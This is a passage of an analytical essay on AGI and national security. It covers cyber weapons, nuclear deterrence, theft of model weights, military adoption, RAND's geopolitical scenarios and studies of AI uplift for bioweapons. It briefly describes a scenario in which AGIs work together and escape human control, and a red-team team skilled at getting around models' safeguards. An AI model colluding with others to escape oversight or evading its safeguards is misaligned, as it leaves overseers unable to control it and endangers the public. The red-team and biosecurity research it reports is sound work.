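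He also thinks cyber weapons could discourage war. When a military system fails, its owner may not know whether an enemy broke it or it broke by itself. Commanders who suspect that their own networks are compromised will have less confidence in any complicated operation, including an attack. But a state with a good cyber weapon has a reason to use it early, since a single repair can make it useless. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) says that surprise matters more in cyber conflict and that states are likely to use cyber weapons in a first strike.

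### From a design to a working weapon

A cyber weapon has a great advantage over other candidate wonder weapons because it doesn't have to be manufactured after a model writes it. If AGI instead produced an excellent design for a swarm of drones, someone would have to build production lines, train units and make what Fearon describes as thousands of further decisions. The people making those decisions have different goals, and each knows things the others don't. Fearon doubts that intelligence alone can remove these obstacles, which are one reason militaries usually adopt new technology slowly.

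Cyber weapons still need organizations to use them, and the armed forces would first have to get access to companies' models. The Washington Times (2025) reported that senators met privately with US Cyber Command and two Pentagon technology offices before Mitre's hearing. Senator Rounds then said publicly that the Pentagon needed outside partners "moving at breakneck speed". In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, the former Secretary of the Navy similarly urges vastly more effort to absorb existing AI without waiting for an uncertain future. A military that had done so could use a sudden breakthrough sooner and would be harder to surprise with one.

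Testing is a harder problem. No one can rehearse a disabling attack on a great power under real conditions, the way engineers can run an air traffic system every day and fix what goes wrong. AGI could build better simulations, but they would still rest on assumptions about systems that the enemy hides and changes, so the owner of a working weapon might have no way to be sure that it works.

### Whether a rival could steal the lead

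An AI model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are stored in a file, and a rival who copies that file gets most of what the developer paid for. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, reportedly cost $78 million. Someone who stole its weights could have used it without restrictions or monitoring, paying only to run it. According to the RAND study, at least one of the most capable models of its time has already leaked and can't be taken back.

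Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts, including 14 current staff of leading AI companies and six government security specialists. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, ranging from ordinary hacking to bribery, planted employees and armed break-ins. For eight of the 38, they judged that the method was probably out of reach for criminals and insiders but feasible for states. They then defined five security levels by the attackers that a system could withstand:

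| Level | Attackers a system at this level can probably stop | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Not specified |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 8 |

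A wonder weapon would need SL5 security, because an American model that threatened China's ability to fight would be one of Chinese intelligence's highest-priority targets. The study concluded in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security agencies. The experts disagreed most about this top level. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best state hackers.

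Companies appear to have been well short of SL5, the highest security level. In *Security*, an undated talk on protecting data centers and model weights, the speaker guessed that most leading labs had roughly finished SL2 and were working toward SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. In 2026, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* proposed a first set of requirements for SL5.

Ideas may be harder to protect from theft than weights. A developer can keep weights on a few guarded machines, but the methods behind them are in documents, messages and researchers' heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways these methods could leak, including casual conversations and conference talks. They conclude that leaks could erase an advantage that took years and billions of dollars to build. Their main remedy is to divide up the knowledge so that few people know all of it. At the higher levels of protection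 this slows research, so a country may have to accept a smaller lead in order to keep it.

The case for a lasting lead is stronger than these findings suggest, because a thief also needs time and hardware. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, so the owner might notice the copying. Running a million artificial programmers takes many chips, and stolen ideas still require a new training run. If the owner needs only a few weeks to use a wonder weapon, a theft that takes six months to become useful comes too late. The owner could also keep the model on an isolated military network, since companies' models are exposed partly because paying customers need to reach them online.

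Rivals can reduce the effect of a wonder weapon without having one themselves, by disconnecting important systems, keeping spare ones and spreading out their forces. A lead in AI therefore has to outlast these countermeasures as well as theft. China has capable spies and its own AI laboratories, so an American lead over it that depends on a single model or method is unlikely to last for years, though it might last long enough to matter in one crisis.

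### The nuclear obstacle

Fearon mainly argues that even a lasting lead in AGI would not let one nuclear power conquer another. He first objects to what he calls "AGI Calvinball", after the game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go. Assuming that AGI can do anything physics allows means assuming that every defense fails. The only rational policy would then be to destroy all AGI research everywhere. Racing to get such powers first would make little sense, because no one could trust even their own government with them.

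He instead proposes limits on what an AGI could predict. If a general chooses a route of attack by tossing a coin in private, an AGI cannot predict the choice before the order goes out. It also cannot reliably forecast events that depend on countless interactions it cannot observe, such as whether a war will turn nuclear.

To escape nuclear retaliation, a state with AGI would need either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defense. The strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same moment. If an attacker had a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 100 nuclear weapons, and each attempt succeeded or failed independently, it would destroy all 100 only 37 percent of the time. Even at 99.9 percent, at least one weapon would survive about one time in ten, and one weapon can destroy the center of a city. Fearon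 also cites Edward Geist, a RAND researcher who argues that combining the data from all the necessary sensors may be beyond any computer, and that decoys can make the task harder.

The most serious challenge to Fearon's position is a cyberattack, which might avoid this arithmetic because one flaw in a shared communications system could disable many weapons at once. He answers that states already keep their nuclear systems largely separate from outside networks and could isolate them further, with codes on paper as another safeguard. He adds that the damage would probably be temporary, so the attacker would have to follow up with a physical attack or overthrow the government before the systems recovered. These replies are sensible, but they rest on his judgment that defenders would find a way to protect their systems, which he does not prove.

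He is more convincing about defense. A shield against missiles would have to cope with decoys and missiles that change course unpredictably, and a determined enemy could deliver nuclear weapons by other means. Russia has already responded to American missile defenses by developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile shield could stop.

Fearon argues that if nuclear retaliation remains possible, a conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction than a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins. Each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more about the outcome may bid higher even if it is losing on the battlefield. For example, North Korea is far poorer than the United States and has far fewer nuclear weapons, but it is still unsafe to invade and has not stopped building them.

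Fearon concludes that neither wonder weapons nor AGI's effects on the balance of power are likely enough to justify an intense arms race or preemptive attacks. Zweibelson would reject this whole approach because he regards AGI as the ultimate asymmetric weapon, greater than any nuclear precedent, and believes that conventional strategy cannot contain it. If he is right, nuclear history is a poor guide. But Fearon uses the term "Calvinball" for assuming a weapon that defeats every defense by definition, and that assumption gives a government no way to choose between precautions.

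The two sides are partly arguing about different claims. Fearon shows that AGI would probably not let China conquer the United States, or the reverse. But Mitre also warned that a wonder weapon could upset the military balance in a particular region, and Fearon allows for that. He writes that better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Taiwan has no nuclear weapons, and an American president might not risk a nuclear attack on Los Angeles to defend it. Even there, Fearon expects AGI to favor the defender on balance, because attackers are exposed when they cross open ground. He also thinks the United States could already make its missiles in the region much harder to destroy.

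A wonder weapon that decides a regional war is much more plausible than one that lets its owner dominate every rival. The threat of a regional defeat justifies protecting forces and networks, but it is a weaker reason than the threat of global domination for a crash program to build AGI. Belief in the more powerful weapon can still do harm, because a rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent may attack to prevent that.

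### A sudden Chinese lead

Cyber Surprise, one of the Day After scenarios that Girven had listed for future reports, starts with a Chinese breakthrough that gives China a sudden lead. RAND ran the exercise six times. In a real crisis of this kind, officials would need to know how close China was to turning its model into a usable weapon. They could learn that a Chinese laboratory had the world's best hacking model and still know little about whether the Chinese military could use it, how soon American developers could match it, or whether American nuclear forces were still secure. Finding out could take weeks, and an official who assumed the worst in the meantime might recommend steps that China would interpret as preparations to attack.

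Some precautions make sense whatever the answers are. In *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025) recommend that the government keep running war games, gain more AI expertise and access, make critical infrastructure more resilient and use AI responsibly in its own cyber defenses. A power company that can restore its grid by hand after a cyberattack is better off whether the attacker is a criminal gang, a Chinese AGI or a million artificial programmers. Such measures also threaten nobody, so China would have less reason to respond in kind.

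## Shifts in power: adopting AGI against inventing it

Most new technologies shift the balance of power more slowly than a wonder weapon would, as states learn to use them. Mitre told the Senate that in military innovation, the ability to adopt a technology has historically mattered more than inventing it first. If AGI follows that pattern, a country could build it first and still lose power relative to a rival that uses it better in factories, government offices and armed forces.

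### Why inventors often lose their lead

Mitre's source is *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who later helped edit the collection by Kreps and colleagues. Diffusion is the spread and adoption of a technology through an economy or military, as distinct from its invention. Horowitz argues that a military's ability to adopt an innovation depends on how much money and organizational change the innovation requires. Innovations that require a lot of both spread slowly, and the few states that master them keep their advantage longer.

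Aircraft carriers are one of his cases. The Royal Navy had the first carrier with a full-length flight deck, HMS Argus, in 1918. But the Royal Air Force controlled the navy's aircraft for most of the next two decades and had other priorities. The American and Japanese navies ran their own aircraft and practised with carriers in large exercises. By 1942 they were fighting battles in the Pacific in which the opposing ships never saw each other.

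AGI would probably cost far more to invent than to adopt, because a finished model can run on rented computers. For adopters, changing how their organizations work would then be harder than getting the model. A ministry could have the world's best model and gain little from it if its lawyers barred staff from using it on the ministry's files.

China's military seems to take adoption seriously. RAND (2026), an analysis of Chinese military publications and statements up to mid-2025, describes AI as central to "intelligentization", a top priority for Xi Jinping that supports the military's goal of matching or surpassing American forces by mid-century. Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *AI and Geopolitics*, found a consensus among the experts they consulted that China was highly unlikely to produce a major new advance in AI. But they thought China might do better than the United States at building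 existing AI into its weapons and working routines, because it had a record of refining technology that others invented.

### Three military balances and a fourth

Mitre expects widespread adoption of AGI to upset the military balances between precision and mass, hiders and finders, and central and dispersed command. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) examines these three balances and a fourth, between cyber offense and defense.

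For decades the Pentagon has preferred small numbers of excellent weapons to large numbers of adequate ones. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes the study's main argument against this preference, which is based on the Lanchester square law, a model of attrition from the First World War. In this model, a force's strength is the quality of each weapon times the square of the number of weapons. The number is squared because a larger force both fires more shots and gives the enemy more targets.

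Suppose 300 autonomous fighters, each nine times as lethal as a drone, meet 950 cheap drones. The fighters' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' strength is 950², or 902,500. The drones win, with about 300 left. Nine to one is roughly the advantage Germany's Me 262 jet had over the American P-51 Mustang in 1945. Burdette and his co-authors think it is about as large an advantage as anyone can expect against a sophisticated opponent.

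Fielding more aircraft used to be the expensive choice because each one needed a trained pilot. ScienceBlog reports the study's estimate that a crewed Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie, so 950 robots would cost about as much as 202 J-20s. With equal budgets, the side buying robots would have 4.7 times as many aircraft, enough under the square law to offset a 22-to-1 advantage in quality.

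The square law overstates the drones' strength, however, because it assumes that all the aircraft on both sides can fight at once. Short-range drones might never reach a battle over the western Pacific, and fighters with longer-range missiles could destroy them a few at a time. Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) are optimistic in *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution* that large numbers of cheap drones could help the United States defeat a major power with bigger forces. But relying on large numbers also favors the country that can manufacture the most drones, and China already makes most of the world's small commercial ones.

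Burdette and his co-authors expect AI to help hiders as well as finders. Finders would seem to gain more, because AI can search satellite images, radar returns and intercepted signals much faster than human analysts. For hiders, they describe "fog of war machines", software that would direct decoys, move troops when no satellite was overhead and transmit fake radio traffic. A 2019 commentary in War on the Rocks used the same term and also proposed planting signs of forgery in an army's genuine signals, so that the enemy's software would have no clean examples from which to learn the difference between real and fake.

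Part of their case is that combining data from many sensors into one picture is "NP-hard", meaning no known method guarantees an exact answer quickly in every case. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because software often finds good solutions to ordinary examples of NP-hard problems, and a missile crew may need only a good guess. Their other argument, that even a superintelligent AI cannot analyze information it does not have, is more convincing.

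The same limit applies to command. The researchers think armies will keep "mission command", in which senior officers set the goals and local units decide how to reach them. They don't expect AI to replace it with a single headquarters that directs every unit, or with swarms of machines that decide everything for themselves. A headquarters may know, for example, that a second enemy column is approaching, while a platoon leader knows that the bridge ahead has collapsed. AI could help both think faster, but each would still lack what the other knows, especially if the enemy is jamming their radios.

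In cyberspace, attackers have the advantage today because they need only one flaw, while defenders have to protect everything. According to the RAND study, AI could help defenders more in the long run by writing code with fewer flaws. That wouldn't fix the old software already in use, which may take years to replace. Defensive AI is also a new target, since an attacker who took it over could gain access to the whole network.

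Burdette and his co-authors advise the American military to look for ways to use AI in mass, deception, mission command and cyber resilience. Much of this goes against the military's habits. An air force used to buying F-35s at about $80 million each has to accept that it will lose many of its drones, and resist adding expensive features to them. As with the carriers, the side with the better technology could be the one that is worse organized.

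### Jobs, propaganda and institutions

AGI could also change a country's power by changing its economy and politics. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) cites a McKinsey estimate that AI could automate 400 million to 800 million jobs worldwide by 2030. That estimate dates from 2017, before the current generation of AI, so it is a poor guide to timing. Still, automation could plausibly affect national power, because a government that taxes wages loses revenue when people lose their jobs, just as more of them need its help.

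Pavel and colleagues describe one scenario in which this weakens the United States. Automation raises unemployment while disinformation campaigns destroy trust in institutions. Occupied with unrest at home, the government does less abroad. It then tries to end its dependence on Chinese manufacturing through protectionism, which slows growth and strains its alliances. Meanwhile, China replaces low-skilled workers with robots and offers surveillance systems, infrastructure and shared computing power to countries in Latin America, Africa and the Middle East.

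The RAND paper gives two reasons why AGI might suit authoritarian governments. It could make surveillance far more thorough, and it could solve the "dictator's dilemma", in which subordinates tell a dictator what he wants to hear. An AGI adviser would be loyal and, the paper assumes, truthful. Its truthfulness is a big assumption, because officials could falsify the data given to an AGI as easily as they falsify reports, and a government that trains its models to repeat the official line may get the same line from its adviser.

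Pavel and colleagues expect privacy laws, civil liberties and public consultation to slow the adoption of AGI in democracies. Slower adoption has drawbacks, but it may also prevent greater harm. Jackson warns that job losses and economic upheaval could provoke a violent backlash like those in some earlier technological revolutions. Workers who have had a say in how their employers use AI may be less inclined to fight it.

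A country can also gain power while its people lose it. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* warns that automation could reduce the value of human labor and let a small group with a huge AI workforce seize power over existing institutions or make them obsolete. Such a state might have a stronger army and a larger economy, so it would count as a winner in a comparison between nations.

### Eight possible futures

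Pavel and colleagues combined changes like these into eight scenarios arranged along two axes. The first is how centralized AGI development is, from a close race among many developers to the dominance of one. The second is who gains power: the United States, its adversaries, neither of them, or nobody because development stops.

| Who gains power | Many developers race closely | One developer leads |
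|---|---|---|
| The United States | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads: the US and its allies adopt AGI fastest and deny their rivals chips | The New '90s: the US controls the best AGI and decides who may use it |
| US adversaries | Cold War 2: China draws level with the US | Authoritarian Advantage: AGI favors centralized rule, and China's influence spreads |
| Neither | The Wild Frontier: AGI is cheap, and companies, criminals and radicals all have it | The AGI Coup: AGIs work together and escape human control |
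| Nobody | The Corked Bottle: an accident leads to a treaty limiting AGI | Mushroom Cloud Computing: China fears permanent decline and risks a war |

In The New '90s, AI is much better at finding flaws in software than at repairing them. The US government therefore decides against letting the technology spread widely and takes direct control of its development, in an unusually close partnership with American companies. Together they build advanced chips and large data centers, which American firms of all sizes use to develop and run AGI. Other countries get AGI more than a year later and take years longer to put it to use. They may lag because export controls kept computing power from China, because strong security prevented theft, or because foreign developers found no way to build AGI with fewer chips. American AGI speeds up research in materials, biology and manufacturing, which enriches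 the country and strengthens its military.

In this scenario, the United States wins by both inventing and adopting AGI, and its advantage is larger in applications than in the technology itself. But the government has to keep AGI from spreading abroad while companies across the country learn to use it, and a rival could steal it from any company with access. Pavel and colleagues also assume that AGI does not undermine the government's legitimacy, and that the country depends much less on foreign suppliers than it does in their more cooperative scenarios. They concede that the historical analogies are weak. The closest they offer are America's position after the Second World War and the Cold War, and Britain's early lead in the industrial revolution.

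In the Cold War 2 scenario, AGI remains so expensive that only large companies and states can develop it, but American restrictions fail to stop China from doing so. The two countries end up with roughly equivalent AGI. Pavel and colleagues count this as a gain for America's adversaries because the United States loses its clear economic and military lead. Both governments try to lock other countries into their own AI products, and both deploy autonomous aircraft, ships and submarines around Taiwan and the South China Sea. The rivalry leaves them little room to cooperate on safety. Pavel and colleagues suggest that each side be more open about its AGI development, and that experts outside government hold "Track Two" talks.

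The Corked Bottle scenario begins with an accident, such as a malfunctioning AI that damages critical infrastructure. Frightened governments agree on a treaty that restricts the development of AGI and lets international inspectors monitor data centers. The United States and China sign it but secretly keep developing AGI, though more slowly. Inspections are patchy, so each government watches the other for indirect signs of cheating, such as a run of scientific breakthroughs or unusually fast economic growth. Both also explore military uses but struggle to test whether the systems are safe. RAND compares the result to a prisoner's dilemma that is stable for the moment but always close to collapse.

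Pavel and colleagues define a halt as stopping AGI before it arrives, so that it has no effect on geopolitics. The halt in this scenario does not really meet that definition, because it produces a treaty, secret programs and constant suspicion. In an earlier version, which they showed to their interviewees, strict regulation simply prevented further development. The published version is more realistic about cheating, but it leaves the report without any scenario in which a halt works.

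### What the scenarios can and cannot support

The 2023 paper by Pavel and colleagues had only four scenarios, all set in the near term and defined by who controls AI. In the first, American companies develop it with little regulation. In the others, the US government takes control of AI, three Chinese organizations make a surprise breakthrough, or governments and companies from many countries form a consortium. By 2025, Pavel and colleagues were asking how AGI would change the balance of power after it arrived. They added futures in which both superpowers lose, a treaty restrains them, fear of decline leads to war, or AGIs take over. The 2023 paper had mentioned that AI could become a geopolitical actor but did not include a scenario for it.

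Their view of whether governments could control AI also changed. In 2023 they wrote that AI lacked obvious inputs to regulate, because data and computing power were widely available, and concluded that governments should focus on limiting the harm. In 2025 they treated advanced chips as an input that governments might control, and export controls as one way to influence how many countries can develop AGI. In early 2023, Matheny had already urged Congress to control chips.

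Pavel and colleagues used assumption-based planning, a RAND method for identifying the assumptions that would ruin a plan if they proved false and the "signposts" that would give early warning. The New '90s scenario, for example, assumes that China has no way around its shortage of chips. If a Chinese laboratory matched the best American models with far less computing power, that would be a signpost that a strategy built on this scenario was failing. The scenarios are useful for this kind of check because their assumptions are explicit.

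The authors chose the eight scenarios for the size of their effects, not their likelihood, so the fact that two favor the United States does not mean there is a one-in-four chance of such an outcome. They assumed that AGI is possible and will be transformative, which rules out a future where it arrives and changes little. They tested and revised the scenarios in 26 interviews, mainly with AI experts, and acknowledge that the results may reflect those experts' blind spots.

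Some of the report's conclusions go further than this method allows. Pavel and colleagues call centralization perhaps the most crucial factor in AGI development. But they chose centralization as one axis of their table, and every outcome appears both with many developers and with one, so knowing the number of developers isn't enough to predict who gains. They also recommend investing in American leadership because it helps in several of the favorable scenarios, but they assumed that leadership when they wrote those scenarios. In the Mushroom Cloud Computing scenario, an American lead frightens China into risking war.

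The RAND paper says it is unclear whether leading in AI brings a geopolitical advantage at all, since a "fast follower" might get the same benefits by copying. But a follower without enough computing power might never catch up.

### Several races at once

If leading in research does not settle the contest, calling it a single race is misleading. Colin Kahl, a former under secretary of defense, and Mitre made this argument in Foreign Affairs in July 2025. Jackson credits them and Predd with distinguishing five competitions, which he calls a pentathlon. The United States and China are trying to develop AGI, adopt AI throughout their economies, dominate the global AI market, and use AI in their armed forces and intelligence services. They also need to avoid a race to the bottom in safety, which both could lose.

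A country can do well in one of these competitions at the expense of another. If Washington lets American companies sell their best chips widely, more of the world will build on American technology, but rivals may get computing power that helps them develop AGI. If it restricts sales, it protects its lead in research but gives other countries a reason to buy from China, which a government that thinks only about who reaches AGI first will overlook.

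RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) strongly emphasizes adoption. Its author, Jackson, thinks American national security circles are preparing for a sprint that one country will win within a few years by introducing AGI. The paper instead proposes a national strategy for a marathon to bring AI into wide use. Jackson credits this contrast to the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding argued that the United States overtook Britain before the First World War, even though Germany led in advanced science such as chemistry. He attributed this partly to the many ordinary mechanical engineers the United States trained, who spread new ways of making machines across many industries.

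Jackson adds that adoption brings problems as well as benefits. In his version of the marathon, the runners carry buckets of stones, which stand for the accidents, misuse and disruption that come with AI. He expects many accidents, drawing on the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument that complex systems with tightly connected parts will sometimes fail in ways nobody foresaw. He also cites a 2026 Deloitte survey of companies that already use AI. Almost a quarter made at least moderate use of AI agents, but only one in five had a mature system for governing them.

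Jackson therefore judges countries by the net benefit they accumulate over time, so a late starter can win. Suppose one country adopts AGI two years before its rival. Each gains 100 units a year from it, but the early adopter loses 40 of those units each year to accidents and disruption, while the more careful rival loses only 20. Eight years after the first country adopts AGI, both have accumulated 480 units, and from then on the rival is ahead.

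These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Jackson describes hypothetical futures without estimating how much damage AI accidents will do, and he assumes that the benefits are large. Care can also delay adoption so much that a country loses more from the delay than it gains from avoiding accidents. A careful country also remains exposed to accidents that start elsewhere, just as a firm with good cyber defenses can suffer when its supplier has none.

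The example also assumes that AGI's benefits stay the same from year to year. If both countries' benefits and losses instead grew by a fixed percentage every year after adoption, the late starter would eventually overtake the early one only if that growth were below about 15 percent. With faster growth, the early starter's two-year lead would outweigh the advantage the late starter gained by being more careful.

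### If AI can improve itself

Many people who favor a sprint expect growth of that kind. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicts that AGI will provide a "decisive and overwhelming military advantage". *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, a skeptical essay from Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, quotes his prediction. It also quotes *AI 2027*, an imagined account of the near future in which defense officials wonder whether a six-month lead in AI could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless".

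The reasoning is that AI will take over the work of developing better AI. The leader's models would then help build stronger models, which would do the next round of research faster. 80,000 Hours warns that this could lead to runaway progress and give one developer a huge advantage. A rival that worked just as hard could still fall further behind every month because its models would be worse at research.

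The size of the effect depends on the speed of research. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that computing needs halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer whose methods were six months out of date needed about 1.7 times as much computing power to keep up. If automated research made methods improve ten times as fast, the same delay would require about 180 times as much, which hardly any rival could afford.

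A tenfold acceleration may be hard to reach, however, because AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes chips and time no matter how clever the researcher is. A laboratory with ten times as many artificial researchers but no more chips would spend much of its time waiting for results. The leader's methods might also leak, which would let a rival skip much of the work.

Even a runaway lead in research would have to be turned into military and economic power. A much better model does not by itself produce drones, retrain officers or rebuild an electricity grid. The historical evidence for this point is weaker than it looks, though, because none of the innovations that Horowitz and Ding studied, such as the aircraft carrier, could help with its own adoption. If AGI means a substitute for human workers, it could do much of that work. It might write the software that connects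 it to old systems, plan a new production line and train the staff.

Some delays would remain, because legislatures have to pass budgets, concrete has to set, and commanders have to trust a system before they risk lives on it. A lead is decisive only if its owner can get through these delays before the rival catches up, and if nuclear weapons do not make the advantage too dangerous to use. A decisive lead is most plausible in pure software, such as cyber weapons and propaganda, and least plausible in armies and industries. If businesses and military units keep taking less time to put each new generation of models to use, the history behind Mitre's claim will be a poorer guide to AGI.

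## Nonexperts and weapons of mass destruction

The more widely a country spreads AI through its economy, the more likely some users will want to do harm with it. Mitre's third problem is that AGI might serve as a "malicious mentor", explaining to an untrained person the steps to a dangerous weapon and how they fit together. Much of the necessary information may already be public, but it is scattered through papers, textbooks and manuals written for specialists. A beginner doesn't know which of them to trust or what to do when something goes wrong. A model can answer the beginner's specific question and follow-up questions, while a search engine can only return more documents.

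### Knowing how and being able to

Mitre's example of such a weapon was malware. Malware is the easiest weapon for an AI mentor to help with because it consists of code, so a model that can explain it may also be able to write it. A biological weapon has to be made in a laboratory. Mitre acknowledged that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is different from building it, but he thought the gap was narrowing, partly because AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, could do some of the work.

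Much laboratory skill is "tacit knowledge", which people acquire through practice and find hard to put into words. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo shows how much this can matter. It had money and trained scientists, but its attempt to spread anthrax in Tokyo in 1993 is not known to have killed anyone. Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway two years later killed more than a dozen people, far fewer than the cult wanted. An article in CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal published at West Point, describes the weapons that terrorists tried to make after September 11, 2001 as crude and not very lethal. It argues that AI and synthetic biology will probably change this, and finds warnings of this credible because they come from AI industry leaders rather than politicians. Those leaders know their models well, but most are not experts on terrorism or laboratory work.

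An AI system could be a malicious mentor without being an AGI. It would need to be good at only one branch of biology or chemistry, and could be bad at most of the work AGI is supposed to do. This problem could therefore arise well before the other four.

It is also hard to measure, because the danger comes from rare events. Suppose that 1,000 people want to cause a pandemic, and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 1 percent. If a model makes each of them ten times as likely to succeed, that chance rises to almost 10 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why a small experiment could miss a large increase in risk. A researcher who watched a few dozen teams would almost certainly see them all fail, with or without the model.

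### The red-team study of January 2024

RAND's best-known experiment avoided this difficulty by scoring plans instead of counting successes. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, asked 12 teams of three researchers to play attackers planning a biological attack that would kill many people. Each team had up to 80 hours to work on one of four fictional scenarios, such as one about a doomsday cult. In each scenario, one team used only the internet, while two others could also use a language model. Experts then scored every plan on a nine-point scale for whether the biology and the operation would work.

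The plans made with a language model scored 0.22 points lower on average than those made without one. Teams using the first of the two models scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only teams, and teams using the second scored 0.56 points lower. None of these differences was statistically significant. The p-value for the overall difference was 0.64, meaning that if the models had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 64 percent of the time. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models of the time could not usefully help with planning such an attack.

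With so few teams, the study could have missed a moderate benefit. Its authors warned that the results were sensitive to who was on each team, and they wanted future studies to include more models and more researchers. An extra team, whose members were skilled at getting around models' safeguards, scored highest. The safeguards may have held the other teams back, or this team may just have been unusually good.

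The experiment also tested only planning, so it could not show whether a model helps a beginner with laboratory work, where tacit knowledge matters most. It used models from 2023, so it is now mainly useful as a baseline and a method.

### How the assessment changed in 2025

RAND published a much more worrying assessment in December 2025. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments overestimate tacit knowledge as a barrier. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. They then identify the elements of success in such technical projects and argue that a language model can describe them in words.

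Brent and McKelvey tested three models released in 2024: Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All three gave accurate guidance on producing a live virus, with poliovirus as the test case. Brent and McKelvey conclude that models can already guide motivated users toward biological weapons.

This is compatible with the 2024 study's finding, because Mouton and colleagues measured whether a model helped beyond what the internet offers, while Brent and McKelvey measured whether its guidance was accurate. A model could be fully accurate and still add little for someone who would have found the same answers in a library.

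Brent and McKelvey's evidence is weaker on whether accurate instructions would lead to a working weapon. They judged what the models wrote but did not have beginners follow it. Their Norwegian example disproves the claim that nobody can do such work without a teacher in the room, but it involved an explosive rather than a virus, and one success doesn't show how many others tried and failed. Their proposal for better benchmarks doesn't depend on settling this. The benchmarks would check whether a model can guide a user through each of the elements of success, so that developers could correct a dangerous model before releasing it.

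AI companies had become more worried too. According to the forum post *How to solve AI biosecurity*, OpenAI reversed its earlier assessment in April 2025 and concluded that its models were approaching "high risk", the point at which they could substantially increase the likelihood of bioterrorism. In May, Anthropic reported a trial in which people using its model Claude Opus 4 did 2.53 times as well as people without it at planning how to acquire a biological weapon, so it released the model under stricter safeguards as a precaution. Like the RAND study, the trial scored written plans, so the difference in results suggests that models had become much better at helping with planning.

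That summer, the research group Active Site tested the other part by having 153 novices attempt tasks in a laboratory, modeled on the work needed to produce a virus. Some had language models and the rest had only the internet. About 5 percent of those with language models and 7 percent of those without completed the core tasks. The difference was well within chance, so the trial gave no sign that the models of mid-2025 helped. But Luca Righetti, one of the researchers, says in the news feature *Bio hazards* that the fact that any novices succeeded should not be dismissed. Whatever the models contributed, it suggests that tacit knowledge is a weaker barrier than many experts had assumed.

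### Where things stood in 2026

Later models are more capable, though not uniformly. An evaluator quoted in *Bio hazards* found that Anthropic's Mythos, a 2026 model, suggested steps that "would actually guarantee failure". A beginner might miss a mistake like this that an expert would notice.

Official and expert bodies nevertheless took the threat more seriously than in 2024. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), published in July, describes language models as able to give meaningful technical guidance throughout the process of engineering a pathogen. RAND researcher Steph Guerra was more measured in August, when she and her colleagues published a report on safeguards. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) quotes her as saying that "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". A few weeks later, in the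 Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (2026) urged governments to build defenses before anyone could demonstrate such a weapon.

In the same week as the RAND report, Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 chosen targets, an important step in developing drugs. The company said it did not offer protein design and some other biological research abilities to general users of its most capable model, because people could misuse them to develop weapons.

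In September Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users had hidden their countries while asking Claude for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins (Kaelber, 2026, *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*). According to Gounder (2026, *Anthropic report*), the users were scientists, and Anthropic blocked them although no law required it to. Their research could have supported a weapons program, but that does not show that it was meant to.

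These cases fit Mitre's description poorly because scientists are not nonexperts. They are closer to a second danger that experts discussed at a meeting described by the Federation of American Scientists (2026). Some participants worried most about general models, which let more people attempt dangerous work. Others worried about specialized biological design tools, which could let skilled people make something worse than they could before. The second group's concern has some historical support. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an Army biodefense laboratory, who needed no mentor, sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001.

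The distinction matters because different defenses work against different attackers. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarizes analysts' argument that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but a state program can mostly only be deterred. Guerra's report recommends nine measures that cover both. Some restrict information or materials, some detect signs of misuse, and some make an attack less attractive. The report counts public health preparedness among the deterrents, because a country that can contain an outbreak quickly is a less tempting target. This deterrence by denial would do little to discourage someone who cares only about killing as many people as possible.

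Biology also currently favors the attacker, according to a 2025 RAND report by Casey Aveggio and colleagues that *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* summarizes. A software company can send a fix to every customer overnight, but a new vaccine takes months to develop and people have to agree to take it.

### The Viral Uplift exercise

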